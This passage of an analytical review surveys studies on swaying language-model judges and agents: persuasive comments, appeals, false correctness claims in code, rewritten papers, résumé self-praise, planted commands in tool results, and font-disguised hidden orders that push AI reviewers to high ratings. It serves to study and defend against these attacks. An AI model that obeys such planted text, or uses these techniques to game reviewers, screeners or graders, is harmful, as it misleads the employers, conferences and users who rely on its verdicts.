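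These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two teams checked different things. Suppose a comment in the library case mentioned that the borrower owned a blue umbrella. Wang and colleagues would exclude any resulting flip from their confirmed successes, because the comment adds a new fact. But the umbrella has no bearing on when staff scanned the book, so a model that changed its verdict because of it would have made an error. Because their check can exclude real errors like this one, the 24 confirmed successes are a minimum for JevOut, and the true number of errors could be much higher.

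There is still a good reason to be strict. In a murder mystery, a new detail about a suspect is evidence, and readers can reasonably disagree about whether it is enough to change the culprit. Wang and colleagues asked their two students whether the added text would change the correct decision, and the students' agreement had a kappa of 0.08, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Clearer instructions raised it only to 0.14, compared with 0.78 for whether the text added a fact.

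The JevOut reviewers agreed far more on a similar question, with a kappa of 0.79 for whether the original answer stayed correct. Part of the gap may come from the materials, because two of the seven JevOut datasets consist of standalone knowledge questions, whose answers background text can hardly change, while all three of Wang and colleagues' benchmarks ask about the text itself. Kappa can also be low when nearly all the labels are the same, so 0.14 doesn't mean that the students disagreed about most cases. The low kappa still supports the decision to count added facts, which people can identify reliably, instead of asking whether the right answer has changed.

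### Is a new reading a new question?

The proof that a flip is an error holds only if the rule and the facts settle the answer. Suppose the library's rule had only required borrowers to return books by the due date, without mentioning scanning. A comment that "returned" includes putting a book in the box would then be a reasonable reading of an unclear rule, and it would be hard to call a model wrong for accepting it.

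Wang and colleagues explain their results by saying that comments succeed where a question leaves open how to read its criterion. But if the reading really is open, R doesn't pick out a single D*, and the proof lacks its starting point. The benchmarks' answer keys fill this gap in the experiment, because each flip departs from an answer fixed in advance, but an employer or a court usually has no answer key.

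They reply that their checker allowed arguments about how the existing wording applies and rejected attempts to rewrite it. They add that anyone who still considers this a change of question can ignore criterion arguments, since the attack still worked without them. The second reply is better, although the other three kinds of argument can raise the same problem. For example, an exception for books left in the box also changes how the rule works.

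The definition looks even less natural in a courtroom. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) point out that a judge has to be open to persuasion, or hearing the parties would be pointless, but shouldn't simply side with the better advocate. They gave judge models 15 appeal cases on which human judges had split, with arguments for each side written by language models of differing ability. All 20 model set-ups, including versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, were persuadable to some extent. The stronger advocate won about 58% to 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge.

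An advocate can win by raising a point the other side missed, which may well improve the decision, or by making the same points more skilfully, which gives the judge no new information. Wang and colleagues' definition counts both as manipulation because neither changes the facts. It has no category for legitimate argument, even from someone the court has invited to argue. Experts also disagree about these cases, so there is no agreed correct decision against which to measure a flip. The definition suits disputes that a record can settle, but it shouldn't be applied to hard questions of law.

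The tasks at the other extreme leave nothing to interpretation. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) used problems whose answers software can calculate, such as whether one number on a web page is larger than another. An outside comment misstated what the numbers meant but didn't change the page's records. Jev 1.14 got 97.5% of the comparisons right without the comment, but chose the attacker's answer in 82.1% with it. The comments contradicted the record and included a statement that they were verified, so they would have failed Wang and colleagues' check. But the resulting verdicts were indisputably wrong, and they show that a clear rule doesn't protect a model that accepts a false account of what the facts mean.

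Li and colleagues also ran something close to Tversky and Kahneman's reflection test. OpenAI's Luna Decisions, which answers without writing out any reasoning, was right on 38.5% of the misleading inputs in a set of 48 tasks. GPT-6 Luna, which is built on the same base model but wrote a little reasoning first (fewer than 30 tokens on average), was right on 95.8%, so the altered descriptions rarely misled it.

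### When the commenter is right

Jev got 80 of Wang and colleagues' 300 cases wrong before anyone tried to mislead it. Under their definition, an outsider who explained one of these mistakes using only the record would be a manipulator if Jev then corrected itself. This seems harsh, and other definitions would not count an honest explanation as manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), for example, limits the term to influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens the target's ability to reason, such as by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information.

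In the *Online Appendix* to their paper, Schwartzstein and Sunderam show how the same kind of persuasion can help or harm. They divide its effect on the audience into two parts. The first is the gain from replacing the audience's current reading of the data with the true one, and the second is the change from the true reading to the persuader's. If the audience was already reading the data correctly, the first part is zero and persuasion can only mislead. Persuasion may leave the audience better off if its original reading was wrong. LEVER's tests cover only cases where Jev's reading was already correct.

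The potential gains from advice look substantial. *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026) gave Jev advice from users, tools and earlier systems, and scored it on errors corrected and errors introduced. Depending on the source, the correction rate ranged from 54% to 73% and the rate of new errors from 19% to 32%. Both rates were highest for advice from tools.

Wang and colleagues would send genuine corrections through an authorised reviewer. This policy is sensible if a reviewer actually reads the withheld comments. But judging changes by source means labelling them "manipulation" because of where they came from, so the manipulation count matches the number of wrong verdicts only if the model's original verdicts were right.

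## How far claims and framing move scores

When Hwang and colleagues added persuasive sentences to wrong mathematical solutions in August 2025, the scores often rose, but only slightly. Later experiments on code, research papers and résumés found effects ranging from none to a jump of four places in a ranking of ten.

### Seven appeals on behalf of wrong answers

The test problems came from six benchmarks, up to 100 from each, and ranged from elementary arithmetic to university mathematics. GPT-4o wrote solutions with a deliberate error in calculation, logic or notation, and people checked that the reasoning in each solution could be followed. Judge models then scored every solution from 0 to 5, with and without an added appeal. The appeals came from fixed templates, five for each of the seven kinds, so none was tailored to a particular solution or judge.

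The most detailed results cover four of the 14 judge models on six benchmarks, giving 24 cases for each appeal. The table's last column averages the published changes over all 24 cases, including those where the score fell.

| Appeal | Cases in which the average mark rose | Average rise in those cases | Average change over all 24 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the judge's supposed earlier verdicts | 22 | 3.6% | +3.2% |
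| Reciprocity for the writer's effort | 23 | 2.3% | +2.2% |
| The judge's identity as a defender of logic | 20 | 2.3% | +1.8% |
| An expert's authority | 18 | 2.5% | +1.5% |
| Flattery | 16 | 1.2% | +0.4% |
| Majority agreement | 11 | 1.4% | −0.7% |
| Pity | 7 | 0.9% | −1.0% |

These percentages are relative to the original mark. When Qwen 2.5 72B judged solutions from the MATH benchmark, the consistency appeal raised the average from 3.48 to 3.59 on a five-point scale, a rise of 0.11 points, or 3.2%. The largest rise in any of these cases was 0.31 points, or 8%, from GPT-3.5 Turbo. These averages don't show how the gains were distributed. A rise of 0.11 could mean that every solution gained about a ninth of a point, or that one in nine gained a whole point and the rest gained nothing.

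Some appeals lowered scores. GPT-4o gave lower marks on all six benchmarks, by 2.6% to 6.5%, when the solution included a claim that most people agreed with it. Qwen 2.5 72B gave lower marks on all six when the solution included a plea for pity, possibly because the sample plea includes an admission that the solution has limitations, which is relevant when the solution is wrong. A claim that an expert had validated the work lowered GPT-4o's marks on five benchmarks. Such appeals to authority raised marks overall, but more than three-quarters of the net rise came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the four judges.

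Combining two appeals could raise scores much more than using one. With Qwen 2.5 14B as the judge, the consistency appeal raised scores on the SVAMP benchmark by 2.6% and the identity appeal raised them by 1.4%, but the two together raised them by 10.6%, from 3.02 to 3.34. Hwang and colleagues list only the ten most effective of the 21 possible pairs, so a typical pair probably has a smaller effect.

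The same model also compared pairs of solutions to 100 problems. Adding the consistency appeal to one solution in each pair raised its share of wins from 36% to 42%. The other solution's share hardly changed (41% to 40.5%), while ties fell from 23% to 17.5%. So the appeal seems to have mattered mainly where the judge would otherwise have called a tie.

Larger models weren't reliably harder to sway. Appeals worked more often on Llama 3.1 70B than on the 8B version, and more often on GPT-4o than on GPT-4o mini, but Llama 3.2 1B was also very easy to influence. The researchers suggest that models that understand language better may also respond to more of what makes an appeal persuasive.

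### Experts, credentials and bare assertions

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on computer programs in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*. They collected 200 correct and 200 incorrect programs in each of five programming languages, all written by people for a beginners' contest, and removed the comments. They then added a one-line comment, which doesn't affect how a program runs, and asked judge models whether the program was correct. In a separate condition, they replaced the variable names with random letters. The table shows how many of the incorrect Python programs each judge accepted.

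| Judge model | Unchanged | Comment crediting an expert | Comment stating that the code is correct | Random variable names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.9% | 39.2% | 49.0% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.5% | 39.8% | 48.2% | 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.3% | 18.7% | 34.7% | 31.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.5% | 16.5% | 41.9% | 18.1% |

Stating that the code was correct made a large difference, while crediting it to an expert made little. This would be odd if the judge were weighing evidence, because an expert's authorship is some reason to trust a program, whereas anyone can label their own code correct. The label may have more effect because it gives the judge one of the verdicts it has to choose from.

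Gemini accepted as many wrong programs with the random variable names as with the statement of correctness, even though random names make a program harder to read and contain no claim about its quality. A judge can evidently respond to features that no human reader would find persuasive. An experiment that adds a claim should therefore also test a neutral change. Otherwise, researchers may attribute to the claim an effect that has another cause.

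Modest comments lowered scores more than boastful comments raised them. When a comment said that a beginner had written the program, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 48.4% of the correct JavaScript programs, down from 67.2%. Across all the judges and languages, comments of this kind changed accuracy by an average of 5.6 percentage points.

Sajeva and Merialdo (2026), in *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, tested the effect of an author's reputation more directly. They attached invented CVs, either impressive or unimpressive, to 500 abstracts, and attributed another 1,000 to famous researchers in the same fields. Four models (two sizes of Llama 3, Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) scored the abstracts on ten criteria, with and without this information. The CVs gave the models new information about an author, while the famous names relied on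 what the models already associated with that person. The added information shifted scores in both directions, and it affected the smaller models less than the larger ones. A reviewer can judge how well an abstract is written from the text alone, though an author's record may be a reasonable guide to work the reviewer can't see.

Invented citations had a clearer effect. When Ye and colleagues tested language models as judges in 2024, fake citations changed about one in seven of GPT-4o's choices, beyond the model's normal variation.

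### Rewriting a paper around the same results

A research paper leaves a judge more to interpret than a short program does. Some conferences have begun to use language models as reviewers, and authors can rewrite a paper to appeal to them without changing the results. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) tested this on 80 rejected conference papers, half written by people and half by AI. Only the abstract was changed, about 3.5% of the text. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 Mini reviewed each paper and rated it out of 10.

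In each of five rounds, a language model wrote several new versions of the abstract, usually four, and the reviewer model rated each one six times. The version with the highest average became the starting point for the next round if it scored higher than the current one. The researchers tried three strategies. The first was to reword the abstract without changing its meaning, which is framing in the strict sense. The second was to write a new abstract from a summary of the paper. The third was to exaggerate the paper's contribution, which goes beyond framing because it changes the paper's claims.

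An attack counted as successful if eight reviews of the new version had a higher average rating than eight reviews of the old one, and the difference was significant at the 5% level. With the best of the three strategies chosen for each paper, about 38% of attacks succeeded. Successful attacks raised ratings by an average of 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 points with GPT 5.4 Mini. The fresh abstracts were the most effective.

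Luck could account for successes on as many as 15% of the papers, because each paper had three chances to pass a test that an ineffective rewrite passes up to 5% of the time. The point gains leave out the papers on which the attack failed. If scores on those papers didn't change, and the success rate was 38% for both reviewers, the average gain over all papers would be about 0.5 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.3 for GPT 5.4 Mini.

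The reviewers' scores for soundness and contribution rose more than their scores for presentation, even though the experiments were the same, so the reviewers weren't just rewarding better prose. The attack was weaker on 20 published papers from *Nature Communications*, where fresh abstracts succeeded for 20% of papers with Gemini 3 Flash and 5% (one paper) with GPT 5.4 Mini. Those papers are about twice as long as the conference papers, so the abstract makes up less of what the reviewer reads.

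In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) let the attacker change much more of the paper. Their system could rewrite the introduction, the discussion and the account of earlier work, and could rephrase the methods, but it could not change the data, tables, figures or proofs. It read the reviews, chose from more than 20 strategies to respond to them, and kept a revision only if the reviews improved. After at most eight rounds, ratings rose by an average of 1.21 points, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point. The average rise was 1.47 points with Claude Sonnet 4, 1.24 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 with GPT-5-mini. Unlike the gains from rewritten abstracts, these averages include failed attempts.

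Framing alone raised one paper's rating from 3 to 6. A model's review had criticized the paper for testing its method on only two datasets. The rewritten paper still had only two, but it described them as complementary, and the next review listed this as a strength.

Simpler rewriting had smaller effects. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had language models rewrite 60 conference papers in a single pass. Ratings from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose by 0.45 points on average. Framing doesn't account for the whole increase, because some rewrites added interpretations that the experiments didn't support, and one of the four prompts included an instruction to try to jailbreak the reviewer. *Review Arcade* (2026) found that superficial automated rewriting raised the overall rating of 36% of papers.

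All these rewrites aimed for a higher rating, so it is hard to separate the effect of favourable framing from that of rewriting itself. Li, Wang and colleagues addressed this in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (August 2026) by rewriting 120 conference papers in opposite directions. For example, one version emphasised the paper's reported advantages over other methods and another played them down. Five reviewer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, rated the papers on a ten-point scale. The table gives the average change from the original paper's rating.

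| What the rewrite changed | Bolder or more elaborate version | More cautious or plainer version |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on the reported results | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Confidence about novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Formality of the technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Complexity of the wording | +0.02 | +0.01 |

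These shifts are small, and the average over all twelve kinds of rewrite is almost zero. For novelty and breadth, cautious rewrites lowered ratings more than bold ones raised them, which is bad for authors who accurately describe the limits of their work. The results also depended on which models rewrote and reviewed the papers. Making all six bolder changes at once raised ratings by 0.29 points when Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the papers, but by only 0.02 when GPT-5.5 did. As a reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5 rated the single-change rewrites 0.22 points lower on average than the originals.

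### One sentence of praise among ten applicants

In a ranking, the effect of self-praise depends on what the other applicants do. In June 2026, Baxi and colleagues asked judge models to rank ten résumés for an IT support job. When all ten applicants had five years of experience and one résumé included a sentence of praise, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved that résumé up by 4.2 places on average. The largest possible average gain was 4.5 places, since equal résumés have an average position of 5.5. GPT-4o-mini moved the résumé up in only 7.4% of rounds, and the average gain was 0.6 places.

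With DeepSeek-V3.2, the advantage shrank as more applicants added the sentence, and it was close to zero once about 80% of them had done so. Arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose that k of the ten applicants praise themselves and that they take the top k places. Their average position is then (k + 1)/2, so their average gain is

5.5 − (k + 1)/2 = (10 − k)/2

A single applicant can gain 4.5 places, but five applicants can gain only 2.5 places each on average, and eight can gain only 1. If all ten add the sentence, the average gain has to be zero, however strongly the sentence sways the model. The drop therefore doesn't show that the model began to discount praise. A screener that scores each résumé separately and advances everyone above a fixed mark might let more people through as more of them added the praise.

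The employer has more to lose when applicants differ in experience. In a pool where half had ten years of experience and half had five, less experienced applicants with the sentence rose an average of 3.0 places when DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked them, and sometimes overtook more experienced ones. When GPT-4o-mini ranked them, they fell slightly on average.

Changes to the rest of the résumé can also affect screening decisions. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) tested open-weight models on 102 invented candidates for 17 occupations. Rewriting a résumé without changing the competence it showed reversed a large share of the decisions, even for the models that were otherwise best at recognising competence.

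### Why some shifts are small and others large

The shifts in math scores may have been small because judges can check a solution step by step. A bare claim that code was correct had a much larger effect, even though judges can also check a short program. It shifted the acceptance rate for wrong Python programs by 12 to 25 percentage points, depending on the judge, while Qwen 2.5 72B's rise of 0.11 points on MATH was about 2% of the scale. The content of the claims may explain part of the gap, since most of the seven appeals give an indirect reason to approve of a solution, whereas the comment on the code states the verdict outright. *Grounded but Not Immune* also found that cues had more influence when they stated a finding as true than when they asked the judge to check it.

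Whether the judge checks the work also seems to matter. When Moon and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases before judging Python programs, the claim of correctness reduced its accuracy on incorrect programs by 6.7 points instead of 11.7. However, the model was less accurate overall when it wrote test cases first.

Peer review offers better evidence that concrete facts limit persuasion. Yang and colleagues found that ratings tended to level off at around 5.0 to 5.5 when a paper's main weakness was a specific gap in its experiments. Their edits made the reviewers more positive about a paper's strengths in 86.1% of rounds, but made the criticisms harsher in 31.6%. A missing experiment usually leaves less room for interpretation than the importance of a contribution does, although the paper with two datasets shows that a reviewer model can be talked out of some factual objections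 too. LEVER's results fit this pattern. Its comments flipped far more decisions about long narratives than answers to yes-or-no questions about a passage.

Tailoring the text to the judge had a large effect in the one experiment that compared several methods on the same papers. The table shows the average gains.

| How the attacker revised the paper | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
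| One rewrite of the full paper after one round of reviews | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| Repeated rewriting of the abstract only | +0.46 | +0.27 |
| Repeated revision of the full paper with no adversarial aim | +0.90 | +0.55 |
| Repeated revision with strategies chosen to answer the reviews | +1.53 | +1.02 |

The most effective method uses feedback to revise the paper and keeps only the revisions that improve the reviews. This selection may matter more than the feedback. Li, Wang and colleagues gave a rewriter one review and asked for another draft, without choosing the best of several versions, and the result was no better than a second draft written without the review. Selection can also exaggerate an effect, since the winning version may simply have drawn generous reviews. Yang and colleagues found that the kind of edit mattered too. The system adopted 49.3% of the revisions that repositioned a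 paper relative to earlier work, but only 27.8% of those that included local polishing.

A small shift in scores can change many verdicts if enough cases lie near the boundary. In Li, Wang and colleagues' experiment, playing the results up instead of down raised ratings by about 0.6 points and the share of ratings at 6 or above, the level of an acceptable paper, by 13 percentage points. A slight push would lift a paper rated 5.8 to that level, but even two more points would not be enough for one rated 3. The average shift alone is therefore a poor guide to how many applicants or authors would receive a different decision.

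Papers with low starting scores gained the most, but persuasion may explain less of this than it seems to. Emphasising the results raised the rating by 1.05 points for papers that the same reviewer model had first rated from 1 to 3, and lowered it by 0.19 points for those first rated from 8 to 10. A paper that got a 3 partly through bad luck will tend to score higher on the next review even if its text is unchanged. A low rating also has more room to rise. Ratings from human reviewers didn't predict which papers would gain, which suggests that the gains depended more on chance than on the papers' quality. Li, Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern, with success rates above 50% for papers that the AI reviewer had clearly rejected and below 30% for borderline ones. Chance probably matters less there, because each starting score was an average of eight reviews.

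The gap between DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini in the résumé rankings shows that the choice of judge can matter more than any of this. It is also unclear whether newer models are more resistant. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 gave little or no reward for rewriting in August 2026, but those rewrites weren't found by searching against the reviewer. LEVER's comments, which were found that way, still overturned many of Jev's correct decisions in November. Running a search like Yang and colleagues' against the newer reviewers would show how much of their apparent resistance comes from the models and how much from the weaker attack.

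## Success rates of claims compared with commands

In September 2026, Wu and Lim planted commands in text that Jev read before choosing an AI agent's next action, and Jev chose the attacker's action in 1.8% of cases. In November, Wang and colleagues added an outsider's bare opinion to cases that Jev had decided correctly. This flipped 17.1% of the decisions, while LEVER's longer search for persuasive comments flipped 34.7%. Wang and colleagues cite the 1.8% as evidence that planted instructions rarely work on models like Jev, but commands succeeded much more often in other experiments on the same version of Jev. In the closest comparison so far, the best commands succeeded more often than the best claims.

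### Why 1.8% and 17.1% don't compare

The two tests defined success differently. Wu and Lim usually gave Jev three options: finish the user's task, call the user's tool again, or call the attacker's tool. Only calling the attacker's tool counted as a success. Wang and colleagues counted any wrong decision that crossed the boundary by a clear margin.

Results also varied by type of case. The opinion, which Wang and colleagues took from Hu and colleagues' benchmark, flipped half of the narrative decisions but only 5.3% of the film ratings and none of the yes-or-no answers, so the overall rate depends heavily on how many narratives a test includes. The 1.8% figure is similarly uneven. In one set of repeated tests, all of Wu and Lim's successes involved one of the 30 goals, dispatching emergency help.

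Both tests allowed one attempt per case, while LEVER could query Jev up to 100 times. When Wu and Lim let a program try 24 rewordings of each command, guided by Jev's probabilities, the success rate rose only to 3.5%. The program succeeded in all 13 cases where Jev had favoured the safe action by 0.1 or less, or not at all, but in only 1 of the 468 cases where Jev's preference was stronger and the command was part of a longer document. So the gap between 1.8% and 17.1% may have more to do with Jev's initial confidence than with the kind of text added.

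Wu and Lim's commands may also have been a poor fit for Jev. They came from InjecAgent, a 2024 collection of attacks on agents built on chatbots, and were for actions unrelated to the user's request. Adding a demand to ignore all earlier instructions reduced the success rate from 1.8% to zero. Adding a claim that the planted text was directly related to the material around it raised the probability of the attacker's action by only 0.003 compared with a neutral introduction. Wu and Lim had decided in advance that anything below 0.02 was too small to matter.

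Commands succeeded far more often when they asked for a different answer to the question Jev was already considering. In October 2026, *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added four short texts to 1,232 test cases, one at a time and without adapting them to Jev's responses. A direct order flipped 22.2% of Jev's correct decisions, and an order to check its answer against the attacker's flipped 31.6%. At least one of the four texts worked in 46.3% of cases. The 1.8% therefore applies only to one kind of task and one set of commands, and it shouldn't be quoted as Jev's general resistance to commands.

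One of the four texts contained no order and just repeated the wrong answer several times, which flipped 15.2% of Jev's decisions. On three of the six typed decision models in the study (KEV, Bosun and Liquid D1), repetition flipped more decisions than the direct order did, with the same cases, text position and number of attempts. A bare repeated word isn't really a claim. But an order to choose an answer also has to name that answer, so the result suggests that some of what looks like obedience is a response to seeing the answer in the text.

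### The same questions, with claims and with commands

Hu and colleagues tested claims and commands on the same 812 questions in September 2026, with one attempt each. The table shows how often Jev's decision changed.

| Added text | Yes-or-no questions | Choice from a list | Position on a scale | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the same request again) | 0.3% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| An outside observer's opinion | 6.1% | 18.4% | 10.6% | 12.1% |
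| The same opinion, reached through an analogy | 3.2% | 8.9% | 9.9% | 6.9% |
| An order to ignore the decision rules | 11.8% | 9.2% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| An order posing as an official override | 13.1% | 10.7% | 3.1% | 10.1% |
| A false note about the expected answer | 9.6% | 8.6% | 4.3% | 8.1% |

The opinion and the strongest order are statistically tied, with a difference of 2.0 percentage points (95% interval −2.1 to 5.9). Hu and colleagues class the false note as an injected command, but it is worded as a statement about the expected answer, so it is closer to an authority cue.

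The commands did no better than the opinions, even though they had a better position. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because the opinions were in the material that Jev was judging, while the commands were inside the operator's question, where an applicant or commenter can't usually write. Position mattered a great deal for the commands, which flipped 15.3% of decisions when they were in the task instructions but only 2.6% when they were in the descriptions of the possible answers.

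Some of the commands' successes on yes-or-no questions probably weren't due to obedience. The order to ignore the rules always demanded the opposite of the intended answer, so a model that obeyed it should have switched in both directions, but Jev switched from yes to no 35 times and from no to yes only twice. Unrelated sentences in the same position also caused mostly yes-to-no switches (12 of 13). The observer's opinion changed fewer yes-or-no answers, but it moved 8 from yes to no and 11 from no to yes.

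The opinion also lowered Jev's confidence more than the orders did in answers that stayed the same. Of 405 answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, 38.0% fell below that level when the opinion was present, compared with about 22% for the strongest order. An application that sends uncertain answers to a person would therefore send many more, even if few decisions were wrong.

The results changed when the attacker could search for better wording. In the revised benchmark from October 2026, a language model wrote candidate texts in batches of 24 and used Jev's responses to improve them. The limit was 96 queries per question for both claims and commands. The texts were mostly of similar length, and the test used the same version of Jev and the same pool of 862 questions. This is the closest to a like-for-like comparison on a typed decision model.

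| What the attacker wrote | Correct decisions flipped | Multiple-choice decisions moved to the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A command presented as a change to the task | 92.0% | 92.2% |
| A forged official notice with a command | 86.1% | 86.7% |
| Flawed reasoning for a wrong answer | 77.2% | 71.0% |
| Irrelevant but suggestive context | 67.4% | 65.6% |
| A third party's opinion | 57.5% | 53.5% |
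| A command inside the description of an answer | 21.1% | 19.8% |

Commands had the two highest success rates, but also the lowest. A filter for command words matched only 17 of the 536 flawed-reasoning texts, and the rest flipped 77.6% of decisions. Because these texts could contain misleading claims, they are a less strict test of persuasion than fact-invariant comments.

Reviewers, which were also language models, discarded any text that might have changed the correct answer. They removed about 31% of the flawed arguments but only 11% of the forged notices. If we count each discarded text as a failure, the success rates become roughly 77% for forged notices, 64% for changes to the task and 54% for flawed reasoning, so commands still succeed more often than claims. These figures are approximate because the reviewers often disagreed with a separate check of their work.

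When Hu and colleagues reused the texts on eight open models, the result reversed, and claims did better than commands on seven of them. The attacker had tuned every text on Jev, so this doesn't show that the open models resist commands written for them. It may mean that a misleading argument carries over to a new model more easily than a carefully worded command.

In a December 2025 study of résumé screening, Mu and colleagues tested planted instructions, invisible keywords, fabricated experience and manipulated job information on the same set of candidates and jobs, placing each addition in four positions. They report success rates above 80% for certain attack types. However, their example of an instruction is a statement that the candidate strongly matches the job, labeled "Instruction", and it contains no command. A test that uses such texts compares different kinds of claims at least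 as much as it compares claims with commands.

### Orders and reports in an agent's work

A false statement can do harm without affecting a score, for example when an AI agent reads it in outside text and copies it into a document it is preparing. In April 2026, *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues) tested this on assistants that could read files, write email and run code.

They compared three cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 was working on software operations and opened a page with a planted compliance alert. The delivery, the styling and the kind of data at stake were the same, but the wording differed:

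- One alert told the agent to update a deployment record. The agent compared the alert with four sources, found that they didn't support it, and left the record alone.
- Another told the agent to put a new identifier in an incident log. The agent called this a prompt injection and gave five objections, but it quoted the planted identifier in its warning, which Wei and colleagues counted as a partial failure.
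- The last alert gave no order. It stated that a system's fingerprint didn't match the live version. The agent accepted this and reported it to a vice president as a serious obstacle.

Wei and colleagues conclude that imperative wording triggers the agent's defences and that declarative wording gets past all of them. That strong conclusion rests on three cases and one model, which Anthropic has since superseded. The comparison also varied more than the wording, because the two orders asked the agent to change a record while the statement only gave it something to report. Reporting a discrepancy is a normal part of incident work and is easier to undo than a false entry in a database, so an agent might be more careful about the entry however the alert was worded. A better test would use an order to report the mismatch and a statement that implied the record was out of date.

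Other results in the same study don't fit a simple rule about grammar. On every model, dashboards that displayed false figures failed to replace the agents' own data, even though a displayed figure is a statement. False regulatory alerts worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, apparently because they cast doubt on correct data instead of offering a substitute. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more vulnerable to malicious instructions from a source it trusted. Attacks through the files that tell the agent how to do its job succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 20% for attacks through web pages.

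A command can also include a claim about who is giving it or why. In May 2026, Rashidi's *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* varied the wording of commands to GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model. The agent had 20 tasks, such as scheduling and file retrieval. The first tool result always contained an attacker's command to take the same harmful action, in one of four wordings.

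A plain, neutral order succeeded in 5 of the 20 tasks (25%), an order that claimed authority in 12 (60%), and an order that assigned the model a new role in 15 (75%). A version that presented the action as helpful to the user had a success rate within that range. Rashidi compared each of the other wordings with the authority version and found no significant difference, though the neutral wording came close to significance (p = 0.054). Comparing the neutral and role-assigning versions directly with the same kind of test gives p ≈ 0.004, so the wording probably did matter, at least between the two extremes.

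All four versions were commands, so the study doesn't test whether a claim can succeed without a command. It shows that false authority can have opposite effects on different models. False authority seems to have helped with GPT-4o-mini, whereas override language made Wu and Lim's commands weaker on Jev. Claude Haiku 4.5 did not carry out the authority version in any position, partly because it often answered without calling the tools that would have shown it the command.

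### Hidden commands in research papers

Researchers have also tested commands on models that review research papers. Keuper found that in 2025 hidden instructions could push acceptance scores close to 100% on susceptible models, according to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026). That paper's own test, from May 2026, covered 12 models and 898 papers from two machine learning conferences.

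Researchers put the same command at the top of each paper, telling the model to give only a positive review. A modified font made the command look like a harmless line, such as a copyright notice, but the text-extraction software passed the real words to the model. The researchers then looked at papers that the same model had rated below 8 out of 10 without the command.

| Reviewer model | Version from | Low-rated papers whose rating rose | Low-rated papers raised to 8 or more |
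|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 67.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 76.8% | 67.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 76.0% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | March 2026 | 65.9% | 56.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 9.5% | 1.8% |

Resistance depends on the model's family as well as its age. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from May 2026, raised its ratings for about three-quarters of the papers it had first rated low, much like its predecessors. Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, did so for only 9% to 13%, depending on the conference. Even these low rates may overstate the effect of the order. Li, Xiong and colleagues compared one review made with the order to one made without it, and a paper with an unusually low first rating will sometimes get a higher second one by chance. They report no repeat reviews of unchanged papers, which would show how often this happens.

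These rates may understate what a determined author could do with a susceptible model. In a follow-up on Gemini 3 Flash, placing the command at the end of the paper raised the ratings of 91% of low-rated papers. Wording had an even larger effect than placement, and the strongest wording almost completely controlled the result. Repeating the command up to nine times brought no consistent gain.

No study has directly compared hidden orders and favourable rewriting on the same papers, but two models have been tested with both. Li, Zhang and colleagues' rewritten abstracts succeeded in about 38% of attempts, with Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 Mini as reviewers. Hidden orders raised the ratings of 76% of low-rated papers with Gemini 3 Flash, but only 8% to 22% with GPT 5.4 Mini, depending on the conference. The abstract experiment required a significant improvement over eight reviews, while the hidden-order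 experiment counted any rise in a single review, so rewriting's advantage on GPT 5.4 Mini may be even larger than these figures suggest. If so, an author would do better with a hidden order on Gemini 3 Flash and with rewriting on GPT 5.4 Mini.

### Why a model might refuse an order but weigh a statement

Developers can train a model to disregard orders in outside text. SecAlign, which Wu and Lim mention, does this by training a model to prefer responses that follow the legitimate instruction over responses that follow a planted one. Training a judge model to disregard statements too would defeat its purpose, because it has to weigh what a résumé or a paper says. Hu and colleagues point out that their observer's opinion contains no instruction for such defences to reject, though they didn't test any of these defences.

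Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified an order as an injection but accepted a false report on the same kind of page, and adding a demand to ignore earlier instructions made commands less effective on Jev. But neither result shows what happened in training, and Wu and Lim say their experiment doesn't establish how Jev processes the added wording.

A simpler possible reason is the software around the model. Many résumé screeners extract fields before scoring, so Zhang and colleagues expect false qualifications to work on any screener and commands only on some. Claims would then have an advantage in hiring even if the model had no training against planted commands.

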